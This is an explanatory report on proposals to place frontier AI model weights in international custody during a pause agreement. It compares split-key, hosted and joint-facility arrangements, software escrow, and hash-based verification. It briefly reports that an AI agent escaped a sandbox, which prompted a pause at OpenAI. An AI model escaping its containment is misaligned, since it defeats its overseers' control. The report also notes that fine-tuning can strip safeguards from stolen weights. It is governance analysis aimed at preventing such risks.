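# International custody of frontier AI model weights

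## What would it mean to place model weights in international custody?

International custody of AI model weights is a proposed arrangement in which a body answerable to several states would hold the weights of the most capable AI models, or the keys to the files that contain them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run it. People who discuss custody mostly have in mind a pause agreement, an international agreement to halt or limit the development of more capable AI. Custody would prevent any one party from having sole control of existing models while the agreement lasts. No custodian of this kind is known to exist.

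### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Training begins with weights that are close to random. The network predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of examples, the network can write code or answer questions about chemistry. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then adjusts the same weights, using worked examples and rewards, so that the model follows instructions and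 declines certain requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Nobody writes these numbers by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes this as a safety problem because no engineer can adjust the hundreds of billions or trillions of weights to give a model a particular goal. It would also be a problem for a custodian, because an official who opened the file could not tell from the numbers alone what the model can do, or whether the depositor (the company or state that hands the weights over) had delivered the right one.

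Inference is the use of a trained model. A computer loads the weights into its chips' memory, combines them with the user's question through many multiplications and additions, and produces an answer without changing the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in chip memory, stresses that the same file serves millions of requests, and that providers spread the work over rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions. A commercial model's weights therefore tend to be in many places at once, some of them on other firms' premises, before any custodian receives them.

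The file is small for what it contains. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte,

which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the copy would take a little over two hours. Developers often use less than a byte per weight. *Kimi K3*, the model card of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the usual technical word for weights, in a format of roughly four bits each. Half a byte times 2.8 trillion makes 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is somewhat larger, at about 1.56.

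### What a thief would gain

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might handle an AI crisis, includes a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a very powerful model. It quotes researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who say weights deserve special attention because they combine the computing, data and algorithmic ideas that went into training, and because a thief could in some cases use the whole model for a tiny fraction of the training cost.

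Theft also defeats a model's safeguards. A company that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and cut off the abuser, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. Many of the model's refusals are trained into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security firm Irregular, RAND and others, notes that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on relatively few examples can remove these refusals and leave the capabilities intact. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes the same weakness in models that developers release on purpose. The change costs little, and nobody can recall the file afterwards, so a custodian could do nothing about a model whose weights had already been stolen or released.

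A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 can run on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, which a modest firm could afford, but serving the public takes data centres full of them. Sources disagree about how much this matters. *CloakLM* describes a competitor's marginal cost of reusing a stolen model as negligible. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) comes close to the opposite view. It supposes that the computing used for training levels off while the computing used to run models grows a hundredfold. The thief would then save a training cost that falls about fourfold a year anyway, and would face a much larger bill for inference. Developers have moved some way in that direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to computing at the time of use. But this argument is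 about a thief who wants to operate on the scale of a leading company. Governments are the thieves that a pause agreement has to guard against, and a government that wanted a few hundred copies for espionage or weapons research would pay far less.

A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, although the method needs an existing model to imitate and so cannot directly advance the frontier. Any custody arrangement that lets outsiders query the model therefore leaks a little of its ability. Gekker and colleagues treat this leak as an open problem even for weights inside tamper-proof hardware.

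### Four questions about custody

"Custody" of model weights may refer to who holds the file, who holds the decryption keys, who owns the model, or who may run it. One party can easily hold the file while another holds the keys, whereas whoever has a gold bar in a vault usually has the key to the vault as well.

Encryption scrambles a file so that it is useless without a secret key. A custodian can therefore store weights it cannot read, and a state that holds the key can control weights stored in another country. Commercial practice already treats the file and the key separately. Under Escrow London's *SAAS ESCROW SINGLE BENEFICIARY AGREEMENT TEMPLATE*, a contract for software that runs in the cloud, the depositor hands over the source code as well as the passwords and keys to its cloud accounts. Gekker and colleagues want designers to decide early who generates, holds and replaces the keys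 for protected AI hardware, because the hardware vendor does so by default with today's protected chips. If a treaty body kept this default, it would give a chip company in one member state a role in carrying out the treaty.

A company that deposits its weights can keep its legal rights in them, just as a bank's customer still owns the contents of a deposit box. Permission to run the model is also separate from possession of the weights. With the right hardware protections, a company can run its model on a customer's own servers and keep control of it, even though the customer has the weights in encrypted form and cannot read them.

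### Four arrangements

In a dormant deposit, the custodian stores a copy of the weights that nobody runs. This is the easiest arrangement to guard because the file needs no users or network connection, and nobody can distill a model that produces no outputs. The deposit by itself doesn't restrain anyone if the depositor keeps another copy, but if the deposited copy is the only one, nobody can use the model.

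In split-key custody, the weights are encrypted and the key is divided among several holders, so that none of them can decrypt the weights alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note about building advanced AI jointly rather than pausing it, describes a version in which nine founding countries would each receive a part of the encrypted weights, and decryption would require the consent of two-thirds of them, or six. This is meant to stop the United States, which would host half of the project's computing, from taking over the project. The note adds the condition "if technically feasible", which is warranted because chips can only compute with decrypted weights. A divided key therefore protects stored weights much better than weights in use.

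In hosted use, the model runs inside the custodian's facility and users receive only its outputs. Forethought proposes offering cheap, restricted access of this kind to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a related design for monitoring inference. An inspector has to know about every running copy of a model, which is very hard if copies can be moved. If strong security keeps the weights inside one data centre, the inspector only has to watch that data centre. Hosted use preserves most of the model's value, but it makes the custodian a service provider that has to satisfy customers and guard against distillation, in which users train their own models on the outputs.

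The joint facility is a data centre that mutually distrustful states guard and inspect together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how two rivals might divide the work in a "trusted cluster". The inspecting side supplies, secures and operates the chips, so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the outer room, where it blocks wires and electromagnetic emissions, checks the operators for storage devices as they leave, and limits how much information gets out. Scher and Thiergart, who write of a "mutually trusted data center", say such infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Both works describe a facility for testing a country's claims about its AI activities. Keeping weights in one for years would extend the idea, and more would be at stake if the states guarding it fell into dispute.

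The table gives the most natural answers to the four questions. A treaty could change these answers or combine arrangements, for example by requiring a split key to start any model in a joint facility.

| Arrangement | Who holds the file? | Who holds the keys? | Who owns the model? | Who may run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant deposit | The custodian | The custodian or the depositor | The depositor | Nobody, unless the conditions for release arise |
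| Split-key custody | The custodian or several states | Several holders, none of whom can unlock it alone | The depositor or a joint project | Nobody, until enough holders agree |
| Hosted use | The custodian | The custodian | The depositor, unless a treaty transfers the rights | The custodian, on behalf of approved users |
| Joint facility | The facility, under the guard of rival states | No state alone | Each depositor | The operators, for tasks that the guarding states accept |

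### The comparison with software escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something and may release it only on agreed conditions. The software industry has used escrow for decades. EscrowTech's *Understanding Software Escrows* (2022), an escrow agent's guide, describes three parties: an owner who licenses the software, a beneficiary who uses it, and the agent. The beneficiary already has the object code, which a machine can run. The owner withholds the source code, which programmers need to repair or change the program, and the agent stores it. The beneficiary fears that the owner will disappear. According to *Investing in business continuity*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, the usual grounds for release are therefore the owner's insolvency or its failure to fix a breach of its maintenance duties.

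Some of this experience applies to model weights. SCL traces failed escrows to rigid standard terms, terms that did not suit the customer, and parties who did not properly carry out the agreement. Deposits also become outdated. One escrow contract gives the depositor thirty days after each new release to deliver the updated code. A treaty on weights would need a similar clause, since developers keep retraining their models.

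Software escrow exists so that the beneficiary can get the deposit when something goes wrong, whereas a custodian under a pause exists mainly to keep anyone from getting it. The software owner keeps its own copy and stays in business, so the escrow agent has no reason to ask what other copies exist. Weights also have no equivalent of the division between object code and source code. The same file can be used to run the model and to train it further, so a release gives the recipient both abilities. Finally, a national court can order an escrow agent to perform its obligations, but no court has comparable power over two nuclear-armed states that disagree about a release.

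### What a pause agreement is

Proposals for a pause mostly define it by the amount of computing used in training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide regime that would prevent training runs above a critical threshold. Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It also moves any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities, and restricts research on better algorithms. People could keep using existing models.

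DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train by the draft's figures, four times what such a treaty would allow any party to use for a new model. R1's weights are already public, so custody could not secure them. But the closed models from before the pause would also have had more training than anyone could lawfully repeat, at least until better algorithms closed the gap, and a party planning a breakout (a sudden return to forbidden work) would want to start from them.

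Scher and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. The industry's language has shifted since then. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, were among those who agreed that AI development needs to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

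## Who has proposed it, and in what form?

Most proposals to put model weights under international control come from people who want several countries to build advanced AI together and must then decide where to keep it. These proposals are part of a large literature. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* reviews forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions of every kind. When plans for joint development mention weights at all, custody is usually one clause among many and applies to models the new institution would train itself. A draft treaty for halting AI development comes closer to the purpose of a pause, but it would give the international agency copies of only the weaker models.

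### A coalition that divides the weights

The most concrete version is Forethought's plan of January 2026, which its author calls "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was a consortium that the United States and a few other countries founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. As with Intelsat, a few countries would agree quickly and others would join later, members would invest in return for shares, and an interim treaty would hold until a permanent one replaced it. The permanent treaty would be due five years after the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

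The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries on which the chip industry depends (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The Five Eyes already share secrets, and the other four have bargaining power because they could withhold essential equipment. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, and leaves China out because it presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. Both could still buy a share as ordinary members. The author concedes that this arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

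Members would stop training frontier models on their own. Any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would need the project's approval, along with oversight to check that the model was not acquiring the ability to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing as anyone would otherwise use, and it would own the resulting models. The plan mainly aims to give the project a temporary monopoly, so that it could slow down or stop for a few months at a dangerous point, and to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

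Custody serves the second aim, and the country Forethought has in mind is the United States, which would lead the project and have a majority of the votes. Forethought describes two defences against an American seizure of the data centres once the project has built AGI. The founding countries would divide the encrypted weights among themselves, and the leaders of all those countries could use kill switches in the data centres. The switches would still be useful once the model was running, when the divided key no longer protected it, but they would not affect copies already taken out of the data centres.

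Forethought relies on very strong information security to prevent theft by outsiders, and on making theft less worthwhile. Countries that agree not to train frontier models would receive a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade. The author wants outsiders to benefit partly so that they have less reason to steal weights or to race.

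All this rests on only a few lines of text. The note's appendix contains a plain-English draft treaty that covers details such as who may buy advanced chips, but it omits both the divided weights and the kill switches. It does include the release of a model's weights among the decisions that need a supermajority. States that signed the appendix as drafted would put half of the project's computing on American territory without either technical safeguard against an American takeover.

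The author calls the note "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and does not expect to continue the line of research it came from. The author tentatively thinks an international project is feasible and desirable, but worries that such an unusual regime would make poor decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. An international project would also involve more participants than a purely American one, which could make the weights harder to protect. Larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, which the author would accept in exchange for more control over the process. American leaders would accept much greater sacrifices for such a project if they expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, but the author thinks they will more likely see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet.

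The choice of founders is a bigger problem for a pause agreement than any of these. The eight countries that would hold the weights alongside the United States are all its allies or close partners. Their refusal to decrypt might restrain the United States, but China would hold no part of the weights and no switch, and would have to trust those countries to refuse. A pause agreement could use the same mechanism with different holders.

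### One site for all advanced AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single international facility that would have custody of the most advanced models because only it could train them. A global moratorium would stop everyone else from developing AI beyond a certain level, and they suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Governments would order cloud providers to block larger training runs, and would back this up with export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The proposal is meant to prevent loss of control. They argue that models can become dangerous during training, so inspecting a finished model comes too late, and that only constant oversight in one place allows somebody to abort a run in time.

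Under this plan nobody deposits weights, because the weights that need guarding are created inside the facility and stay there. The consortium would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant models like GPT-4, but the proposal does not explain how it would obtain them or whether the companies would have to give up their own copies. Several companies now have much stronger models, so a moratorium on these terms would start with the world's most capable weights outside the facility meant to contain them.

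The facility's computers would have no connection to outside networks. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of imprisonment. They could not take similar jobs after leaving. *Taking control* (2023), which presents the same consortium as one of a set of policies against extinction risk, adds regular vulnerability testing. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb with about 130,000 people, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that several people spied on the project for the Soviet Union, and that perhaps the most important was Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists.

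The site would have to be in a neutral and secure country, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore because it has good relations with both the United States and China. Neutrality may protect a data centre less than it once did. According to *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf during hostilities in June 2026 on the grounds that their computing supported one side's military operations, and the outages spread to neighbouring states outside the conflict. A host state could stay neutral but be unable to stop the consortium's members from using the consortium's models for military purposes.

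Any state could join MAGIC, and members would share its benefits, starting with scientific results. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this openness conflicts with security. They propose broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research, and the consortium would vet findings carefully before sharing them, even with member states. Most members would therefore give up advanced AI in favour of a facility they could not see into. The proposal deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to this and how they would enforce it in law.

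An earlier and much shorter sketch came from Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who by that October was chairing the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. His *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), describes a thought experiment called the Island. Experts who wanted to build "God-like" AI would have to do so in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and a system could leave for commercial use only once it was provably safe. The essay does not specify who would own the weights or which states would guard them. Hogarth cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of risky research. CERN shows that states can run an expensive laboratory together for decades, but it is a weaker precedent for keeping results inside the laboratory,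 because its founding convention requires it to publish them.

### Allied projects and access for members

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Members might include the United Kingdom, the Netherlands or France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Rivals would probably not be invited, although the partners might share redacted safety results to reassure them. The project is meant to reduce the pressure to race and spread the cost of training, which Belfield expected to reach $10 billion to $100 billion per run within a decade. Its computing clusters would be in the United States, and American national security agencies would protect them. Private developers could continue their work, but the partnership would get the newest chips first, and eventually perhaps be the only one to get them.

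Belfield sees two ways to share a model once the project has trained it. The partnership could keep the weights and let users in member countries send queries, which would limit theft and misuse. Or, if security were good enough, it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member state, which would adapt the model and offer it to domestic users. Members may prefer the second option because they want the weights themselves, and because a model runs more efficiently close to its users. An international agency would monitor the licensees for copying and for fine-tuning that gave the model dangerous abilities.

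Belfield compares this transfer to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under international inspection. The comparison makes weights seem easier to safeguard than they are. An inspector can detect diverted uranium by measuring the stock carefully, but a licensee that copies a weights file still has the original, so nothing appears to be missing. Each new licensee would also be another site to guard. The central option is the better basis for custody, though Belfield does not choose between the two. Belfield ranks the allied project first of three options on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other criteria, but behind a national project on security and last on feasibility.

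*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls on "bridge powers" to pool their computers, researchers and data and build frontier models without the United States or China. Bridge powers are countries with considerable AI talent and infrastructure that cannot keep up with the frontier alone. The memo warns against dependence, since a state that relies on foreign models can lose access to them. Events have since given this argument some support. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that on June 12, 2026 the American commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

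The blueprint leaves the handling of weights to the founding members. An endnote lists the options: the partnership could license its models, run them centrally for members, release them openly or combine these. It assumes licensing for illustration. In another endnote, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a single state can easily restrict access to a model to protect its own advantage, but that member states with different interests would find blanket withholding harder to sustain. They count this as a benefit. Under a pause, it would be a weakness, because the custodian's main duty may be to withhold the weights for years.

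### Copies for inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts instead with a ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training thresholds as Scher and colleagues' agreement, plus a limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and offer the draft as an illustration. Under Article IV, a state must report the larger permitted training runs in advance to a new international agency. If the agency asks, the state must also hand over the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

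The purpose is inspection, and the agency could order the state to pause the run if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. An agency that inspected often would accumulate weights from many countries over the years, but Article IV has few rules for holding them. The agency must "maintain robust security practices" and keep information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. The article sets no date for returning or deleting the copies, and it leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that nobody has written.

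This collection would also be the wrong one for a pause, because it would consist of models trained under the treaty's limit. The article does not require anyone to hand over a model that already existed, so the strongest weights in the world would stay where they were. MIRI accepts this because it thinks controls on chips and research can prevent the next step. A later version relies even less on handing models over. In MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, inspectors can review the code and data in person at the training site, and requests for model data at particular checkpoints are optional.

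Scher and colleagues also reject the joint projects. They count MAGIC among the plans to avoid a race through shared development, and object that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. If they are right, a custodian should have no mandate to build anything. Hausenloy and colleagues would reply that their consortium would stop building whenever it could not prove its systems safe, so part of the disagreement is over whether an institution full of ambitious researchers would stop.

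Sorted by the four arrangements, the proposals look like this:

| Proposal | Who would hold the weights? | Who is left out? | Nearest arrangement | Place of custody in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nine founding states, a part each | China and Taiwan as founders, though they may join later | Split-key custody, with hosted use for others | One clause |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium, at one site | All other developers | Joint facility, but run by a single body | Central to the design, for new models only |
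| Hogarth | A secure facility, not further specified | All other developers | Joint facility, in outline | Implied |
| Belfield | The allied project, or licensed bodies in each state | Rivals of the United States | Hosted use, or transfer to licensees | A choice for a later phase |
| Abecassis and colleagues | For the founders to decide | The United States and China | Undecided | An endnote |
| If Anyone Builds It | The agency, as copies on request | Nobody | None of the four | One clause on monitoring |

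None of these proposals calls for a dormant deposit, in which model weights are held in custody and left unused. An idle model would serve no purpose in the plans to build AI jointly, and MIRI's proposal would let people keep using the models they already have. MAGIC comes closest to making custody central, but its main emphasis is on who may train new models.

### Custody and escrow by name

Some work from 2026 does use the words "custody" and "escrow". Gekker and colleagues suggest that hardware-enforced custody of weights could give states a basis for verifiable promises about where a model runs and who has access to it. They present this as one possible benefit of a technology whose main purpose is to stop theft. If chips could not run a model outside agreed conditions, an international body might need to control only the conditions and the keys, and the company could keep the weights.

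*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines escrow as a way for the United States to make a promise of AI restraint credible. The United States would deposit some of its resources and lose them if it broke the promise. The paper identifies several problems. It is unclear when the United States should get the deposit back, and a schedule based on dates or AI milestones might not send a credible signal. Any politically feasible deposit may look small compared with the gains from powerful AI. A country with such AI might also be able to steal its deposit back, although the holder could perhaps destroy it first.

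If the deposit were model weights, the problem of size would shrink, because the weights are a large part of what a government would need for a breakout. The problem of timing would remain, because rival states would have to agree in advance on what counts as safe enough for a release. The threat to destroy the deposit would be weaker, because destruction only hurts a depositor that has kept no other copy.

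A proposal for binding international rules can also call for wider access to AI instead of custody. Stauffacher, writing for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, calls for a treaty limited to extreme risks, such as loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks. It would apply to models trained with roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond earlier systems. The treaty would regulate what these models may do. Stauffacher does not address who should hold them, but urges development banks to fund open models that any country can download and adapt. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject any binding regime that looks like an attempt by the leading powers to stop others from catching up, and will want access as part of the same deal. This objection would apply especially strongly to a custodian that locked away the best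 models, and of the plans above, only those with hosted use or licensing would do much to answer it.

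## What would custody add to a pause, and could the custodian know it held the only copy?

The case for adding custody to a pause agreement has four premises:

1. A party that keeps the weights of a strong model can break out of the pause faster than a party that has to train a new one.
2. Other parties can monitor the use of a model only if they know where every copy runs, which in practice means confining the weights to a few sites.
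3. Rivals will believe in that confinement only if someone other than the model's owner controls the sites.
4. The custodian can find out whether any other usable copy exists.

If all four conditions hold, custody makes a breakout slower and gives other states more warning. A limit on training does little to meet any of them, because it applies to new models and leaves existing ones with their owners. The hardest condition to establish is that no other copy exists. A custodian can check fairly reliably that it received the right file, but has no comparable way to check that the depositor kept no copy.

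### How kept weights speed up a breakout

A government that wants to break out of a pause needs chips, people who can use them and a model to start from. Custody affects only the model. Scher and colleagues concede that chips may be a weak point in their draft treaty, because it lets existing AI chips keep running. A country that flouted the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose the ordinary uses of AI that the draft tries to preserve.

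The time custody adds depends mostly on how many chips the party can get. Suppose a model took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train, and the party controls 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and running at 40% efficiency. Training a replacement would take

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about 290 days. With a million chips it would take a month, and with 10,000 about eight years. A party that had kept the weights would skip this stage. Custody thus costs a party with few chips a great deal of time, and costs very little to one that can seize back a national fleet of data centres. It works best alongside tight controls on chips.

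Further training may also make an old model more capable than it was when deposited. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pre-training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. A party that kept an old base model could try to repeat this step in secret, without a large pre-training run. A custodian would therefore need the base model and the intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished model.

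Models that can do AI research are a more serious worry. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues called for a halt before anyone trains such a model, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for a shortage of chips. They accepted that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and that this takes more invasive measures than their draft contains. A year later, Lorica reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If he is right, a party that keeps today's weights also keeps the ability to do some AI research with them.

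Any estimate of how much faster a breakout would be is still a guess. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including how long an actor would need to reach various AI milestones from different starting points.

### Why monitoring needs confinement, and confinement needs an outsider

Barnett and Scher favour a global halt to both the development and deployment of frontier models. A training limit does not restrict deployment, which can happen wherever there is a copy of the weights and enough chips. To oversee deployment, Scher and Thiergart would prefer to confine the weights to a few monitored sites. They rate the feasibility of this as medium and estimate it would take one to five years to develop.

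Scher and Thiergart also consider looser arrangements. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but those chips may not be secure enough. Another option is to run a small part of the model, such as a single layer, in a monitored data centre and let the rest run anywhere, but this fails if someone can reproduce the missing layer. An authority could also control what nearly all the world's AI chips may run. Scher and Thiergart think this might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than 64 cutting-edge chips, and probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware. Kimi K3 needs eight cutting-edge chips, which is below the 64-chip threshold.

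A rival would not trust the owner alone to confine the weights. Scher and Thiergart want security that holds even against the country operating the data centre, and that country has the best opportunity to take a copy. Scher and colleagues expect that if states submit chips voluntarily, China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding some. Model weights are far easier to hide than a rack of chips. A custodian with its own staff, or a site that the rivals guard together, could ease the suspicion.

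A custodian in another country would still have the weights if the depositor's government withdrew from the treaty. Foreign inspectors stationed permanently in the company's own data centre would probably provide equally good monitoring with less upheaval. But if the company's government ordered them out, they could only raise the alarm, and the weights would stay in the building. The custodian would lose its advantage over inspectors if the depositor's own country hosted the facility, or if the depositor had kept a copy.

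### Limits on capability leave the weights with the labs

The proposals that leading AI companies made in late 2026 would limit how capable the next models can be. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post by Altman and Brockman, calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The limits it proposes could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Under Pachocki's version, each lab would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The labs would keep their weights throughout.

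Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's figures and offers to collaborate on shared measures, but objects that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning and so misses an important source of capability. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that labs under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Moving the weights to a custodian would not answer these objections to perplexity as a measure.

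Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think limiting pre-training perplexity would help as one component of a larger regime, but rank it below other proposals for slowing AI. One problem is that labs could game the limit. They point out that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that this model would score badly on ordinary text.

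Anthropic's chief executive has gone further and called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) discusses its five principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of these principles addresses who holds the weights, although evaluators with that access might learn where a company keeps them.

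The omission makes sense because these plans are for companies that keep building, but it leaves each company able to resume at will. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment). OpenAI began that pause by its own decision and could end it the same way. Competitors may accept this for a few months, but a state that fears a rival's breakout would want something harder to reverse.

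### What a hash can prove

Nuclear inspectors detect theft by subtraction. For a given plant and period,

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 300 should have 900 left. If inspectors find 875, they ask about the other 25. Measurement errors make the result less certain at large plants, but taking uranium still reduces the amount left. Copying a weights file leaves the original intact, so the same check would find nothing missing however many copies had been taken.

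The usual check for files is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and nobody can work back from the number to the weights. A company could therefore publish the hash of a secret model on the day states sign the treaty and deliver the file months later. If the custodian computes the same hash from the delivered file, it has the file the company declared. To cheat, the company would have to prepare two files with the same hash, one real and one worthless, which would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts (3 followed by 38 zeros) with a sound 256-bit function.

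Scher and Thiergart describe how to connect that number to the model people use. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, can hash the weights and accompanying code during tests and during everyday service, so that inspectors can compare the two hashes. Inspectors could also re-run parts of the training and check that the resulting weights match. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is one to four years away and are unsure whether existing AI chips are secure enough for it. Re-running is also difficult because large clusters do not always round a calculation the same way, and one different digit changes the entire hash.

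The custodian can't use the deposited file's hash to tell whether other copies exist, because the hash would be the same whether the company had kept none or fifty. Inspectors could search the company's drives for files with that hash, but they would find only exact copies. If the company had encrypted its copy or changed a single weight, the search would miss it, and the company would still have a model that worked just as well. The custodian also can't tell from a hash whether the company declared its best model. A company with a stronger, unannounced model could deposit its second best and still pass the check.

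*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking that a state's declared uses of computing are what it claims, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Hashes help only with declared models, so a custodian would need other evidence about undeclared ones.

### What evidence could there be that no copy remains?

The best evidence that the custodian held the only copy would be a log of every copy made since training began. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses AI chips that record traces of their own activity, and separate devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept data passing between chips. With enough of this equipment, inspectors might be able to track a model from its first checkpoint to the custodian's vault. But states could probably evade these methods until research on them advances considerably. The methods are also meant to oversee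 thousands of chips working for months, so they might miss a copy stored on a drive, which uses no AI chips.

Logs are more useful for future models than for existing ones. For a model that a company has already trained, the record would begin with the company's own account of where the file has been, including any rented servers. A pause would prevent most of the future models that could be logged completely, so the custodian would mainly hold existing ones.

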